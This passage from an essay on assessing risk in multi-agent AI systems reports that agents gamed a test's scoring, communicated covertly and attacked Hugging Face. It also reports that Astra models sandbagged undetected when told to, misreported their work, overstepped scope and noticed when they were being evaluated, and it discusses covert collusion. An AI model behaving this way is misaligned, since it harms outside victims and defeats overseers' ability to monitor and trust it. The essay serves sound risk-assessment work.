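With four committed agents and *m* at 65 per cent, this is about 77 per cent. The researchers calculated how often five such partners would produce each number of dismissals, then used those frequencies as weights to average the recorded responses. The forecast is the value of *m* for which this calculation returns the same value.

| Committed agents | Forecast dismissal rate | Observed dismissal rate |
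|---|---|---|
| 2 of 12 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| 4 of 12 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 of 12 | 68.0% | 68.5% |

These forecasts were very close, though a constant guess of 65 per cent would also have met the researchers' target of within five points. Forecasts for groups of 24 and 48 also met the target, but most were slightly too high.

Whether agents could see each other's reasoning also affected the results, but not in a consistent direction. With one alert, three committed agents who gave arguments raised the dismissal rate by 21 points when the honest agents' reasons were hidden, and had almost no effect when those reasons were visible. With another alert, visible reasons reduced the effect of six committed agents but made the group more willing to dismiss the alert in the first place. The groups with visible reasons also reached capture earlier on average, where capture meant that at least three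 quarters of the honest agents dismissed the alert for three rounds in a row. A rule that makes a group less responsive to attackers can therefore leave it closer to capture.

### When the shape of the network matters little

In both experiments, every agent could see or meet every other, so neither tested whether the shape of the network matters. Dhayalkar (2026) varied the shape in *Network Topology Does Not Matter* and found little effect. Classical consensus theory assumes that agents move towards the average of their neighbours' opinions. In the theory's simplest form, the group's average never changes, and the connections determine how fast everyone reaches it.

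Dhayalkar measured how eight small models (0.5 to 9 billion parameters) changed their confidence in a claim after receiving a peer's confidence in it. Depending on the model, between 5 and 24 per cent of the changes moved away from the peer's confidence, which could not happen if the model were averaging the two. Many models' confidence also drifted up or down regardless of where it started.

Even a small drift in confidence adds up over many rounds. If each round raises the group's average confidence in a claim by 0.02, a group that starts at 0.3 reaches certainty after 35 rounds and one that starts at 0.7 reaches it after 15. Both groups become certain even if the claim is false.

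Dhayalkar then ran groups of 12 agents on four networks, including a ring and a star. Changing the network moved the agents' final confidence in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. In simulations of 10,000 agents based on the measured responses, connectivity explained almost none of the differences in final confidence. For four of the eight models, the simulated groups came to believe the false claims.

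This is good evidence that each model's own drift can matter much more than who talks to whom. But what agents say to each other is equally part of the pattern of interaction, and the wording of their messages had a large effect in the same simulations. With one Qwen model, average confidence ended at 0.30 when agents stated their views assertively and at 0.61 when they hedged.

The groups also consisted of identical agents, so one neighbour was much like another. The shape of a network is more likely to matter when its members have different skills or access, a case Dhayalkar did not test. In the financial-report team, for example, cutting the link between the agent that extracts the figures and the agent that analyses them would stop the work.

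### How much a small minority can do

The three studies of opinion and choice seem to disagree about small committed minorities.

| Study | What each agent sees | Effect of committed agents | After they leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Marzo and colleagues | Everyone's current opinion | Fewer than 10% can tip some groups | The new opinion can last |
| Magistrali and Shani | Its last five meetings | Dismissals rise from 61% with 2 of 12 committed to 68% with 5 | The average moves back towards its earlier level |
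| Dhayalkar | One neighbour per round | 10% move the average by at most 0.15 and often prevent agreement | Not tested |

Much of the disagreement comes from how strongly a group responds to its own opinion. A change lasts only if this feedback is strong enough to sustain the new opinion without the people or agents who started it, which in De Marzo and colleagues' formula requires β above 1. Magistrali and Shani estimated that a one-point change in their group's dismissal rate would lead to a further change of at most 0.90 points, so the effect should fade once the committed agents leave. However, the margin of error included values above 1, and some groups crossed back over the capture threshold during recovery.

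The effect of the minority's size also depends on how much agents see. In Dhayalkar's simulations, each agent heard from one neighbour in each of 30 rounds, so when 10 per cent of agents were committed, it heard from a committed agent about three times on average. The committed agents always stated 95 per cent confidence in the claim, whether or not it was true, and this sometimes went against the model's drift. They mostly broke up agreement instead of winning the others over. In the simulated groups of one Qwen model, the share of runs reaching consensus fell from 91 to 17 per cent.

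Even for one model, the number of committed agents needed to change a group's view can depend on the question. In a De Marzo experiment with 50 ordinary Gemma agents, adding 35 committed agents permanently changed the group's view on gender classification, while adding 225 changed its view on energy only until they left. To find out how large a minority is dangerous, an assessor therefore has to test the particular model on the particular question, under the actual rules about what each agent sees.

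### The Hugging Face incident

The count of units can depend heavily on unplanned coordination, as an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows. During internal cybersecurity tests, agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they coordinated the attack over several days through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 1,200 agents, each in a separate closed environment, used the board. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 of them took part in the attack, although people had first believed that only one or two did.

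Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents found within four hours a general way to cheat on the test, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it.

Suppose all 1,200 agents were equally capable. Counted separately, they have an effective number of 1,200. If the 700 that joined the attack count as one unit with 58 per cent of the total capability, the effective number is about 3. Counting models instead would give a number close to 1, since one internal research model drove most of the activity, as Underhill (2026) reports in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*.

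A description of the agents' capabilities written before the incident would have recorded that they were skilled at attacking software and that some safeguards were reduced for the tests. That was enough to show that a containment failure could do serious harm. But an assessor who examined each closed environment separately would have seen 1,200 agents with limited access and missed that they could pool their discoveries.

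Adding the agents' goals to the description might have been falsely reassuring. All of them were trying to succeed at the test, and none is known to have gained from another's failure, so their goals resembled those in the compatible market. Compatible goals made it easier for the agents to cooperate, but the victim was outside the group, so compatibility among agents does not necessarily make them safe for others.

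A good record of dispositions would have given more warning. OpenAI later blamed the breach on tendencies that included gaming the reward, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks and communicating without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* that OpenAI traced the breach to tests on 7 May. But one agent refused to take part because it judged another's actions to be malicious, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of the investigation.

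Describing the pattern of interaction would have helped only if the assessor had recorded the actual pattern rather than the intended one. OpenAI says it meant most agents to stay isolated from each other, although it let some delegate work to others. A diagram based on that design would have shown few connections. Evidence of the actual connections existed by 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert that staff traced to the message board. They decided the test did not need to stop, as Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The main attack period began ten days later.

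Nobody knows how much the board added, because there was no comparison group without one, and a few of the agents might have broken in alone. The investigators also had only six days at OpenAI's offices. In its technical report, OpenAI plans to address all three parts of the description by tightening limits on network access, monitoring agents' reasoning more closely and changing how it trains its models.

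## What each description implies for assessing risk

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI could study its agents' abilities, tendencies and connections together. Most assessors have less access and time, so they have to choose what to measure first. That choice affects the risks they find and the remedies they suggest. The table compares the three kinds of information, treating each as if it were all an assessor had.

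| | Capabilities | Goals and dispositions | Pattern of interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessor measures | Skills, resources and permissions, and each agent's share of the total | What each agent gains from the others' success or failure, and how it behaves under different instructions | Who can reach whom, what they can see, and which rules someone enforces |
| Risks this catches | One agent overpowering the rest, or doing severe damage alone | Rivals with a reason to attack, and agents that exceed their instructions | Collusion, errors that spread, and groups that pool their abilities |
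| Risks this misses | Weak agents that act together | A rare hostile agent with great power | An agent that can do harm without anyone's help |
| Remedies this suggests | Limit the strongest agent, or spread capability more widely | Retrain agents, or select models that behave better | Change the rules, or cut and monitor connections |

A remedy for one risk can make another worse. Giving D more computing power would reduce A's dominance of the four-agent market, but it would also make D more dangerous if D were hostile. Training all four agents to cooperate might prevent attacks but also make price-fixing easier. Cutting the links between them could hinder collusion but would also stop them from warning each other about fraud.

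### Many small agents that act as one

Suppose ten agents sell the same printer and each has 10 per cent of the capability in the market. The effective number of units is 10, and the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, calculated with shares in per cent, is 1,000. The 2023 US merger guidelines called a market highly concentrated only above 1,800. An assessor who saw only the shares would probably conclude that buyers were safe.

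Let the price be 100 minus the total number of printers sold, and let each printer cost 40 to supply. If every agent chooses its own output as the best response to the others, the price is

40 + (100 − 40) / (10 + 1) ≈ 45.

If the ten agents instead limit their total output to what a single seller would choose, the price is 70. Buyers pay about 54 per cent more per printer and get 30 printers instead of about 55.

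Adding more sellers might not lower the price. With twenty independent agents, the price would fall to about 43, but it would stay at 70 if the new sellers joined the arrangement. The number of agents is still useful to know, because an arrangement among more agents is usually harder to maintain when each can gain by selling a little extra.

In a theoretical companion to their market experiment, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue that audits of one agent at a time miss collusion. Each agent may faithfully pursue its owner's goal, and the harm comes from how the agents adapt to each other. They might hide signals in product descriptions or in the timing of price changes. An assessor could test for collusion by lowering one agent's costs. If that agent were competing, it would normally sell more, so unchanged output would deserve a closer look.

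### A powerful agent that behaves well

Suppose a marketplace uses a single agent, E, to detect fraud. E can freeze any account and has 80 per cent of the usable capability, while four sellers' agents have 5 per cent each, so the effective number of units is only 1.54. Someone who looked at the shares alone might recommend dividing E's work among ten agents from different suppliers.

Whether that would help depends on how E behaves and who checks its work. Suppose E has a 1 per cent chance each year of trying to freeze every account without cause, and the staff who review its decisions stop 90 per cent of such attempts. The chance of serious damage is then 0.1 per cent a year. Each of the ten replacements could freeze only a tenth of the accounts, but staff would have less time to watch each one. If they stopped half of the attempts, and each replacement had the same 1 per cent yearly chance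 of making one, the results would be as follows.

| | One agent | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one agent does damage in a year | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| Average yearly damage, as a share of the largest possible loss | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Largest loss from one agent's misconduct | All accounts | A tenth of accounts |

On average, dividing the work among ten agents makes the damage five times as large. Still, a marketplace that could recover from losing a tenth of its accounts but not all of them might reasonably prefer the ten agents.

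The low figure for E also depends on the reviewers catching its mistakes. If E became better at hiding them and the reviewers caught only half, its average damage would rise to 0.5 per cent, the same as for the ten. Concentration is therefore a false alarm only while supervision works, so an assessor has to test the supervision as well as the agent.

### A hostile agent that looks rare

A survey of goals can fail in the opposite way. Suppose 999 of an ecosystem's 1,000 agents are harmless, and the remaining one is hostile and holds 30 per cent of the total capability. An assessor could truthfully report that 99.9 per cent of the agents are harmless, but that figure would be badly misleading.

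A random sample of 50 agents has only a 5 per cent chance of including H. If the assessor instead chose agents with probability proportional to their capability, each draw would have a 30 per cent chance of picking H, and ten draws would have about a 97 per cent chance of including it. Even a rough estimate of capability therefore makes a survey of goals much more useful.

How much friendly agents reduce risk also depends on their power. In the thought experiment where one AGI in ten is aligned, the aligned tenth could protect humanity only if it held enough power.

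Weighting agents by capability works best when an agent's power determines how much harm it can do. It would not have identified the one copy of Qwen that left a group two units short of its target, because that copy had the same money and moves as every other agent. An assessor therefore also needs to look for agents that the others depend on.

### Sorting failures by what the agents want

Hammond and colleagues begin their taxonomy of miscoordination, conflict and collusion with the agents' goals. They ask whether the agents' objectives are identical, partly overlapping or completely opposed, and whether people want the agents to cooperate, as on a team, or to compete, as in a market.

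A failure to cooperate counts as miscoordination only if the agents have identical objectives, meaning that they rank every outcome the same way. This is true of agents on a team that wins or loses together, but not of agents that each want a prize only one can win.

Conflict covers agents whose objectives overlap only partly. Hammond and colleagues define it as any outcome where some agent could do better without another doing worse, which includes wars, lawsuits and overfishing a lake. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual attack counts as conflict because both agents would prefer mutual restraint. In Deadlock, mutual attack doesn't count because every other outcome is worse for at least one of them. Two agents with Deadlock preferences could therefore flood each other's shops with fake orders without being in conflict by this definition, however much their customers suffered. An assessor who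 uses the taxonomy should record harm to outsiders separately.

Collusion is cooperation where people wanted competition, and none of the three descriptions includes what people wanted. Two agents that order supplies for the same hospital are doing their job when they share their plans, but sharing plans may be a crime if the agents work for rival sellers. The agents could have the same abilities, goals and connections in both cases.

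The taxonomy also gives a strong reason for recording goals alongside capabilities. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating and predicting each other. The same improvements may worsen conflict and collusion, because more capable agents can pursue their objectives more effectively at the expense of what people wanted. An assessor who knows only that every agent in a market has become more capable therefore cannot tell whether the risk has risen or fallen.

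### Which description reveals each risk factor

Besides the three kinds of failure, Hammond and colleagues list seven factors that can lead to them. The last column below matches each factor to the information that would best reveal it. This matching is an interpretation, and some factors could be matched differently. Selection pressures, for example, can favour dangerous capabilities as well as harmful tendencies.

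| Risk factor | What can go wrong | Mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents with private information deceive each other or fail to reach a bargain | Interaction |
| Network effects | An error spreads, or many similar agents fail at once | Interaction |
| Selection pressures | Competition favours agents with harmful tendencies | Disposition |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to each other create feedback loops | Interaction |
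| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or use commitments to threaten others | Disposition and interaction |
| Emergent agency | A group acquires abilities or goals that no member has | Capability and disposition of the group |
| Multi-agent security | Many agents attack together, or one breach leads to others | Capability and interaction |

Interaction appears in five of the seven rows partly because Hammond and colleagues left out any risk that could arise in much the same way with a single AI system, such as one powerful agent doing damage alone. The list therefore can't show what proportion of all risk comes from interaction.

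Interacting agents can cause harms that nobody's goals explain. Hammond and colleagues link the "flash crash" of 2010 to network effects and destabilising dynamics, but not to miscoordination, conflict or collusion. Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva (2025), in an essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describe the crash as a 15-minute fall in the American stock market that cost about $1 trillion. Trading programs made it worse by reacting to one another. An assessor who had recorded only what each program was trying to earn would have had little warning.

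### OpenAI's decisions about Astra

Developers use both kinds of evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI restricted one version of its Astra model mainly because of what it could do, and held back the next version because of how that version behaved.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model's capabilities determine how much protection it needs. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

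In August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It confirmed the classification on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). A model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can do either of the following:

- find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them, without human help;
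- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, all in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate work with experts, it escaped from a protected browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

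OpenAI at first limited Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to people defending networks. The decision depended partly on what Astra could do and partly on whether it would attack anyone without being asked. To test the second, OpenAI gave Astra the hardest tasks from the evaluation the company's agents had been taking when they broke into Hugging Face, with nearby security systems as bait. Without its production safeguards, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went after the bait in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did.

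The restriction also depends on dispositions, because the public version of Astra still has the underlying skill and OpenAI relies partly on training it to refuse. In tests designed to trick the models, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times with Astra would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses programs to screen requests and watches high-risk accounts more closely.

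OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September for different reasons. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it had also become less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. OpenAI thus had to choose between persistence and restraint, an example of how a disposition can be too strong as well as too weak.

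A capability rating did not settle whether OpenAI would release later models, either. In October, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra to all ChatGPT subscribers on several paid plans, although it too met the Critical threshold. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that Terra kept the protections built for Astra and was more likely than its predecessor to stay within scope.

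GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The model's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes its results on most alignment tests as similar to GPT-6 Astra's, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. That sounds close to the reporting problem in GPT-6.1, which OpenAI shelved. However, the comparison is with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 may still be more honest than GPT-6.1.

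### Testing whole populations

OpenAI explained both decisions by what a single model could do or tended to do. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives some attention to interaction in a chapter on unintended communication between agents, including how the model engages with messages from outside agents. Such tests are useful, but they can miss behaviour that is rare in one agent and likely in a large group.

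Suppose one agent in a thousand would set up an unauthorised message board, and the others would use it once it existed. Testing 100 agents separately would miss this behaviour about 90 per cent of the time, but in a population of 1,200 there is about a 70 per cent chance that at least one agent would set up a board. Testing how each agent responds to an existing board would reveal part of the danger, but the assessor would also need to see what the agents did after pooling their discoveries.

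Researchers already test populations of agents on a small scale, as in the experiments with shared funds and mixed groups of models. Testing products from competing companies together is harder. In 2025 Boulanin and his co-authors wrote that no framework required or enabled AI laboratories to run such tests. They suggested secure, neutral environments where agents from different providers could interact, with organisations such as the International Telecommunication Union helping to coordinate the tests.

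Hammond and colleagues similarly recommend testing whether groups of agents acquire dangerous abilities, running open-ended simulations, and checking how well the results match real deployments. The last check matters because a simulation in which every agent can see every message would be a poor guide to a market where agents see only prices.

Tests of single agents would still be useful alongside population tests, because they take less time and make it easier to find the cause of a failure. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* points out that bad behaviour by individual agents does not always make the whole system behave badly. An assessor who finds that a population is safe might therefore still want to know whether any of its agents would be dangerous elsewhere.

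### When capability tests are wrong

Capability tests are more reliable when they find a dangerous capability than when they find none, because a model that fails a test may be able to pass it with better tools, or may be underperforming on purpose.

OpenAI tested the last possibility directly by pushing GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors. *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI had instructed it to do this, so the result shows that Astra could hide its abilities, not that it does so unprompted. Still, the result makes any low score weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability. When the later GPT-6.2 models did slightly worse on some biological tests, thezvi wondered whether they had deliberately underperformed.

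Even when a model tries its best, a test may not measure everything it can do. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute stressed that such results show only a model's minimum capability, and it thought the true level was probably higher.

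### When disposition tests are wrong

A disposition test has to predict what an agent will do in situations that nobody has tried. Even without any deception, an agent that behaves well in 100 independent tests could still misbehave about 3 per cent of the time, because an agent with that rate would pass all 100 about 5 per cent of the time. If users gave it 10,000 similar tasks, that rate would mean around 300 incidents.

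The 3 per cent figure is also reliable only if the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that GPT-6 Astra was remarkably aware of being evaluated, which raised the concern that it behaved well to pass. The system card for Astra's successor, GPT-6.2, describes more signs of such awareness.

To see how much this matters, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is harmful, and that harmless models always pass. If the tests caught every harmful model, a pass would reduce the chance of harm to zero. If half of the harmful models would recognise the tests and pass anyway, the chance after a pass would be

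0.05 / (0.90 + 0.05) ≈ 5.3 per cent.

If nine in ten would pass, it would be 0.09 / 0.99, or about 9.1 per cent, and the assessor would have learned almost nothing. Repeating the same tests would not help. The assessor would need a test the model could not recognise, or evidence from ordinary use. OpenAI tried something close to this with a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its staff. In that simulation, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol.

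Different tests can also rank the same models in opposite orders. OpenAI found Astra much less willing than Sol to attack the bait in its security test. But Mint reports that in a simulation, the UK institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers. Perhaps the two situations triggered different tendencies. Skill could also explain part of the difference, because only a capable enough agent can complete such an attack. An assessor who counted only completed attacks could mistake a less capable model for a more restrained one.

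Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, found a more general lack of agreement between benchmarks. They tested 12 models on four benchmarks, which covered harmful requests, hidden instructions in documents or web pages, and pursuing a goal in ways that break its implied limits. They measured how closely the four rankings of the models agreed using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). W was 0.10, while four random rankings would average about 0.25, so a model's rank on one benchmark was no guide to its rank on the others.

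The benchmarks may still be sound, since a model might resist hidden instructions and still cut corners to reach a target. This means a single safety score would hide most of what an assessor needs to know. Li and colleagues also found that benchmarks focus more on external dangers, such as malicious users, than on risks that come from the agent itself.

Findings about an agent's dispositions also go out of date when an operator changes its instructions or a developer retrains the model. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model on 1 September and shelved that model's successor later that month. Further training doesn't always remove a bad tendency. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite research in which standard safety training failed to remove deceptive behaviour and created a false impression of safety.

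Misconduct in a test is stronger evidence than good conduct, but it is not conclusive, because a model that recognises the situation as artificial might attack on the assumption that nobody will be hurt. The assessor would still have reason to worry, since a model could wrongly assume the same about a real system.

### Capability as a limit, disposition as a guide

One sensible way to assess risk is to use an agent's capabilities to estimate the worst it could do, and its dispositions to estimate how likely that is. Suppose agent P has access to a bank's payment system and could lose $10 million on a single job, while agent Q controls one shop's account and could lose $20,000. Both have behaved well in 100 tests, but either might still misbehave on 3 per cent of jobs. At that rate, the average loss per job would be $300,000 for P and $600 for Q.

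Test results that are good enough for Q might fall far short for P. To bring P's average loss down to $600, the assessor would need to show that it misbehaved on fewer than about one job in 17,000, which would take about 50,000 tests without any misbehavior. It is more practical to reduce what P can do, such as by limiting each payment or requiring a person to approve large ones. This is the best argument for starting with capability, and it fits OpenAI's practice of using the capability rating to decide how strong the other safeguards must be.

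The most serious objection to using capability tests to assess the worst case is that they show only the minimum the agents can do, and a worst case depends on the maximum. Permissions set a firmer limit, but the assessor has to check the actual permissions, because the agents in the July incident had connections that nobody intended.

Setting a limit for each agent does not set one for the ecosystem, because agents that pool their skills and access may do damage that none could do alone.

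The worst case can also be too broad to be useful. Almost any coding agent that can change a company's files could delete them all, so an assessor choosing between five such agents would find the same worst case for each. Only their dispositions (or the company's backups) could distinguish them.

Damage and likelihood partly depend on each other. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its visible reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Greater capability may therefore raise both the chance that misconduct goes unnoticed and the damage it could do. Dispositions also affect damage, because an agent that persists after every setback can do more harm than one that stops at the first refusal. An assessor could account for this by estimating the chances of small, medium and severe harm separately, instead of multiplying one probability by the damage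 in the worst case.

Strict limits also hinder legitimate work. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some of it, including work by people trying to find flaws in their own networks before an attacker does.
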